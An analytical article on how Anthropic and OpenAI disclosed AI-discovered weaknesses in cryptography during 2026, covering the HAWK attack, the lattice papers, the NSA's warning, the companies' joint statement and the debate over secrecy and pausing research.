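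In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer would have such a shortcut. Nobody has built one that powerful, but in 2024 the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics, so a remedy existed before AI models found any weaknesses.

Switching to a new encryption method is slow. A mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the old method, unlike a programming error, which usually affects one product and can be fixed by its maker. An organisation has to find all the affected products, buy or write replacements and make sure they still work with everyone else's. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared the job to fixing the millennium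 bug. NIST found that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to start protecting their most important systems with the new methods, and until 2035 to finish the rest.

New encryption also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

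### HAWK: a weakness nobody was relying on

In July Anthropic had published full details of a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that NIST was considering as a future standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million.

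Anthropic reported the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry. On 28 July it published a paper with working code, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. HAWK was not in use, so nothing had to be replaced.

Outsiders could also check the claim easily. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that anyone could run the code on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys. He was more cautious about a second result that Anthropic published that day, an attack on a simplified version of a widely used cipher, because nobody could run it. Claude took a week to find that attack, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. If a company keeps such a result secret, outsiders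 can't look for mistakes in it.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people could still use HAWK securely, but not efficiently enough for it to compete. He had an interest in defending his own design, but Green reached much the same view.

Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. It thought academics, governments and industry would all need to help answer this question.

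### The lattice papers and a weekend of rumour

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. The main paper describes a quantum attack that is theoretically faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Against keys of normal size it is slower than known attacks, which are also impractical. Independent researchers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

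People were already using these standards, so outside review mattered more than it had for HAWK. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November. Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government. On the day of publication, a panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. The panel advised organisations to keep switching to the standards, though The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) notes that the panel also expected the attack to improve. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December.

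Anthropic disclosed the unfavourable part too. In the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), it wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use, and that the other three papers had raised its confidence in a different kind.

The weekend before publication, on Sunday 29 November, Anthropic security engineer Steve Weis posted a link to the panel's new website, where cryptographers said they were preparing to respond to a significant incident. People guessed that a company had broken the internet's encryption. Weis then explained that the panel was independent and that his post was not an announcement, but did not say whether anyone's systems were safe. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

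Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, reassured cryptocurrency owners on his own initiative. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to calm people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). His complaint is fair, because Anthropic could have announced on Sunday that its coming papers did not threaten any system in use, which would have told an attacker nothing useful. Any developer that briefs experts privately needs a similar statement ready in case the news gets out.

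### The announcement of 2 December

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the government are separate from the lattice papers and more serious, because they affect methods people rely on today. Neither company has said when it reported them. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with both companies on whether AI could break encryption, hours before the lattice papers came out.

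On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle military and intelligence work, to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum encryption. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, but did not name a company, a method or a finding. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA's instructions include listing where systems use encryption and planning to replace hardware that cannot be updated. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that owners should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. The next day NIST promised to speed up its timetable for retiring the old methods but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

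Officials could therefore tell people what to do without describing the weakness. This worked only because replacement standards already existed, and switching to them was the remedy whatever the weakness turned out to be. Without those standards, an announcement would have frightened people and helped attackers while giving defenders little to do.

But urging everyone to hurry to the new standards revealed part of the secret, because it implied that the weakness was probably in the methods they replace. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, had been briefed and wrote on X, "No, we can't give you all the details yet," according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. When another user pressed him about what was affected, he told them to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two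 main older methods. Such a hint is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but officials may have accepted the risk because organisations that had put off the switch for years needed a reason to start.

### What the companies disclosed and withheld

Three days later, on 5 December, the companies published a joint statement, which appears on the website of OpenAI.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
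|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They are in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and have always been there | Which methods they affect, how an attack would work and how much computing power it would need |
| The discovery | Each company found weaknesses separately in recent months, while testing unreleased models | The exact dates and the methods |
| Reports | The companies told the US government "promptly" and consulted it on what to disclose and when | When they reported, and whom else they briefed |
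| The danger | There is no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | How long that assurance should hold |
| Their response | They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks | Whether they have paused any research |

The companies said they look for weaknesses because they want to know what a model can do before they release it, and because finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They did not explain each omission. Defenders' need for time is a good reason to withhold the methods, since organisations will need years to replace the weak encryption and a working attack could spread in a day.

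The case for withholding the dates is weaker. A rival might learn something from them about how quickly a model can find such weaknesses. But without them, outsiders cannot tell whether "promptly" means two days or two months, and OpenAI had recently taken 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it already had on record. The companies could at least give the dates to the congressional committees that oversee the NSA.

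The companies' own plans are the most informative part of the statement. Both had expected to take several more years to move their systems to post-quantum encryption, but they now plan to finish by the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. A company would not speed up such expensive work just for show, so a layperson can reasonably conclude that both companies expect the danger sooner than they once did.

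The three disclosures differ mostly because of who was using the encryption and what they could do about it.

| | HAWK, July | Lattice papers, November | Weaknesses in the joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone at risk now? | No, it was only a candidate | No, the attack fails at the key sizes in use | Not immediately, according to the companies, but people use the affected methods |
| Remedy | Withdraw the candidate | Keep switching, and make systems easy to change again | Replace the old methods, which takes years |
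| Published | The paper and working code | Four papers with proofs | A general description |
| Who can check | Anyone who can run the code | Specialists who can follow the proofs | The companies and whoever they or the government allow to see the evidence |

Outside review can give the public a second opinion on a claim whose evidence has to stay private. No independent panel has published one on the weaknesses described in the joint statement. Review cannot by itself make it safe to publish the evidence. If 21 cryptographers had confirmed a practical attack on the encryption that banks use, that would have been a reason to keep the attack secret.

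### How a significant threat can fail to be immediate

In its announcement, the NSA called the AI discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The companies wrote that their findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Someone who hears both statements may think the NSA is exaggerating or the companies are hiding something.

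But the NSA made both kinds of claim on the same day. It also signed a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026). "Significant" describes how much harm an attack could do, and "immediate" describes how soon one could happen.

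The two words may also apply to different people. Suppose an attack becomes practical in 2032. A foreign ministry starts replacing its encryption in 2027 and finishes at the end of 2030. In 2029 it sends a cable under the old encryption that must stay secret for ten years. A spy who copies the cable can read it in 2032, seven years too early. A shopper who sends her card number the same day loses nothing if the card expires in 2031. The ministry therefore faces a significant threat today, even though nobody can yet read either message.

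Officials denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so a few systems could still be in immediate danger. They may not have intended this distinction, but a minister who plans to repeat the statement should ask whether there are exceptions.

Many readers got a message that was more alarming or wrong. LBC summarized the companies' warning as saying that the encryption underpinning the internet "is no longer safe". National Law Review's *6 Steps Businesses Can Take to Heed Recent Federal Warning* told companies that AI could now get around "existing quantum cryptography". That is close to the opposite of the truth, since the agencies were recommending post-quantum encryption. The timing probably encouraged this mistake, because Anthropic had published an attack on the mathematics of the new standards two days before the NSA warned about the old ones. A manager who confused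 the two announcements might have postponed the switch to post-quantum encryption.

The companies explained on 5 December that the warning was unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers. The agencies could have said so on 2 December, with a statement like this: "Some older encryption is weaker than experts believed. The new standards are not affected, and this warning is not about Anthropic's recent papers. Most people need only install updates, but organisations with long-lived secrets should start replacing the old encryption now." This is better than a vague assurance that there is no immediate threat, because it tells people what to do. In the vaccine experiments, messages similar to that assurance reduced trust. The statement also reveals nothing that officials had not already made public.

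### The reported request to pause research

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. The request followed a discovery other than the lattice results, according to a Financial Times report cited in Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*.

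According to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), Axios reported on 6 December that the companies had not broken the encryption in use but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, it explains the word "immediate" better than anything in the companies' statement, because the danger would depend on who could assemble enough computers. Axios also reported that Google had made similar but more limited progress, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

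The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, an essay published that week, she argued for disclosing findings carefully but continuing the work, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement and noted that American laboratories are not the only ones.

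Goldwasser's argument is strong if rivals are close behind, because a three-month pause would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that an adversary was about to find. If rivals are years behind, theft is the greater danger, and each new result gives a spy more to steal. Ducas said that a human researcher reached results similar to Claude's attack on HAWK later the same week, which gives Goldwasser's argument some support. But by then the researcher may have known that an attack existed, and HAWK's designers had already seen three or four near misses.

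The NSA's reported request was also narrower than a ban, since it allowed small teams. Those teams could be compatible with Goldwasser's "careful disclosure" if they kept testing widely used methods and told defenders what they found. The bigger disagreement is about people outside those teams, because university cryptographers now use the companies' models, and safeguards that stop a model from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption may also stop researchers who are trying to repair it.

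It is unclear whether the companies agreed to the request, which the joint statement does not mention. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) concluded that the companies appeared to be continuing their tests, but it relied on a sentence in which they were summarizing Goldwasser's view. A Turkish account of the Axios report, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, says nobody knows which companies complied.

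### Britain's second opinion

The British government agreed that the threat was significant but not immediate. Whitehouse told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about methods in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. His statement is the closest the public has to independent confirmation, but he gave no details and did not say whether British experts had examined the mathematics themselves. Britain's intelligence agencies also work closely with the NSA.

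He was more open about the risk to ordinary people. He said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. The remaining problem was mainly in the internal networks of large organisations. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked people to be concerned but "not be alarmed".

Britain also kept its existing targets of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest, which Whitehouse considered sufficient. The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, said 2031 was too late, and OpenAI and Anthropic evidently did not want to wait that long themselves. Outsiders can't judge whether Whitehouse or Badenoch is right without knowing how soon an attack might become practical, and the companies and governments are withholding that along with other facts.

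### Trusting a remedy without seeing the problem

The NSA is delivering this warning, but its history gives people reason to ask why they should adopt what it recommends. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random-number generator into a NIST standard. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the generator a back door. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. In 2015 the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 to stop NIST from consulting the NSA or the CIA to alter cryptographic standards, but the measure never became law. Its sponsor, Representative Thomas Massie, wrote on 5 December 2026 that AI would inevitably discover the NSA's secret back doors, if it had not already. Nothing published suggests that the new weaknesses are back doors.

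Users of the new encryption standards do not have to rely on the NSA alone. Cryptographers outside government have spent years attacking the standards in public, and the lattice papers were another serious attempt. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only that would make experts trust it more. The review panel also recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. An attacker has to break both methods in a well-designed hybrid, so a bank that distrusts the new standard can add it without giving up the old one.

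The public can therefore check the fix much better than the problem. That is enough for someone deciding whether to install an update, but not for a legislator deciding whether the companies reported quickly or whether the NSA should be able to halt research.

Details of a software flaw normally stay secret until the software's maker has issued a fix and users have had time to install it. If the companies waited until 2035, when US agencies are due to finish switching, they would keep the details secret for about nine years. Others would probably find the weaknesses before then. Neither the companies nor the government has announced a date or a condition for publishing more.

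The companies could, for example, promise now to publish their findings once critical systems had switched to the new standards or someone else had made the discovery public, whichever came first. A few independent cryptographers with security clearance could read the findings and confirm in public that the weaknesses are real, that they do not affect the new standards and that the danger is not immediate. The companies could also publish a cryptographic hash of their reports, as Anthropic did in April for software flaws it could not yet describe. Once they released the reports, outsiders could compare what the companies knew in December 2026 with what they told the public.
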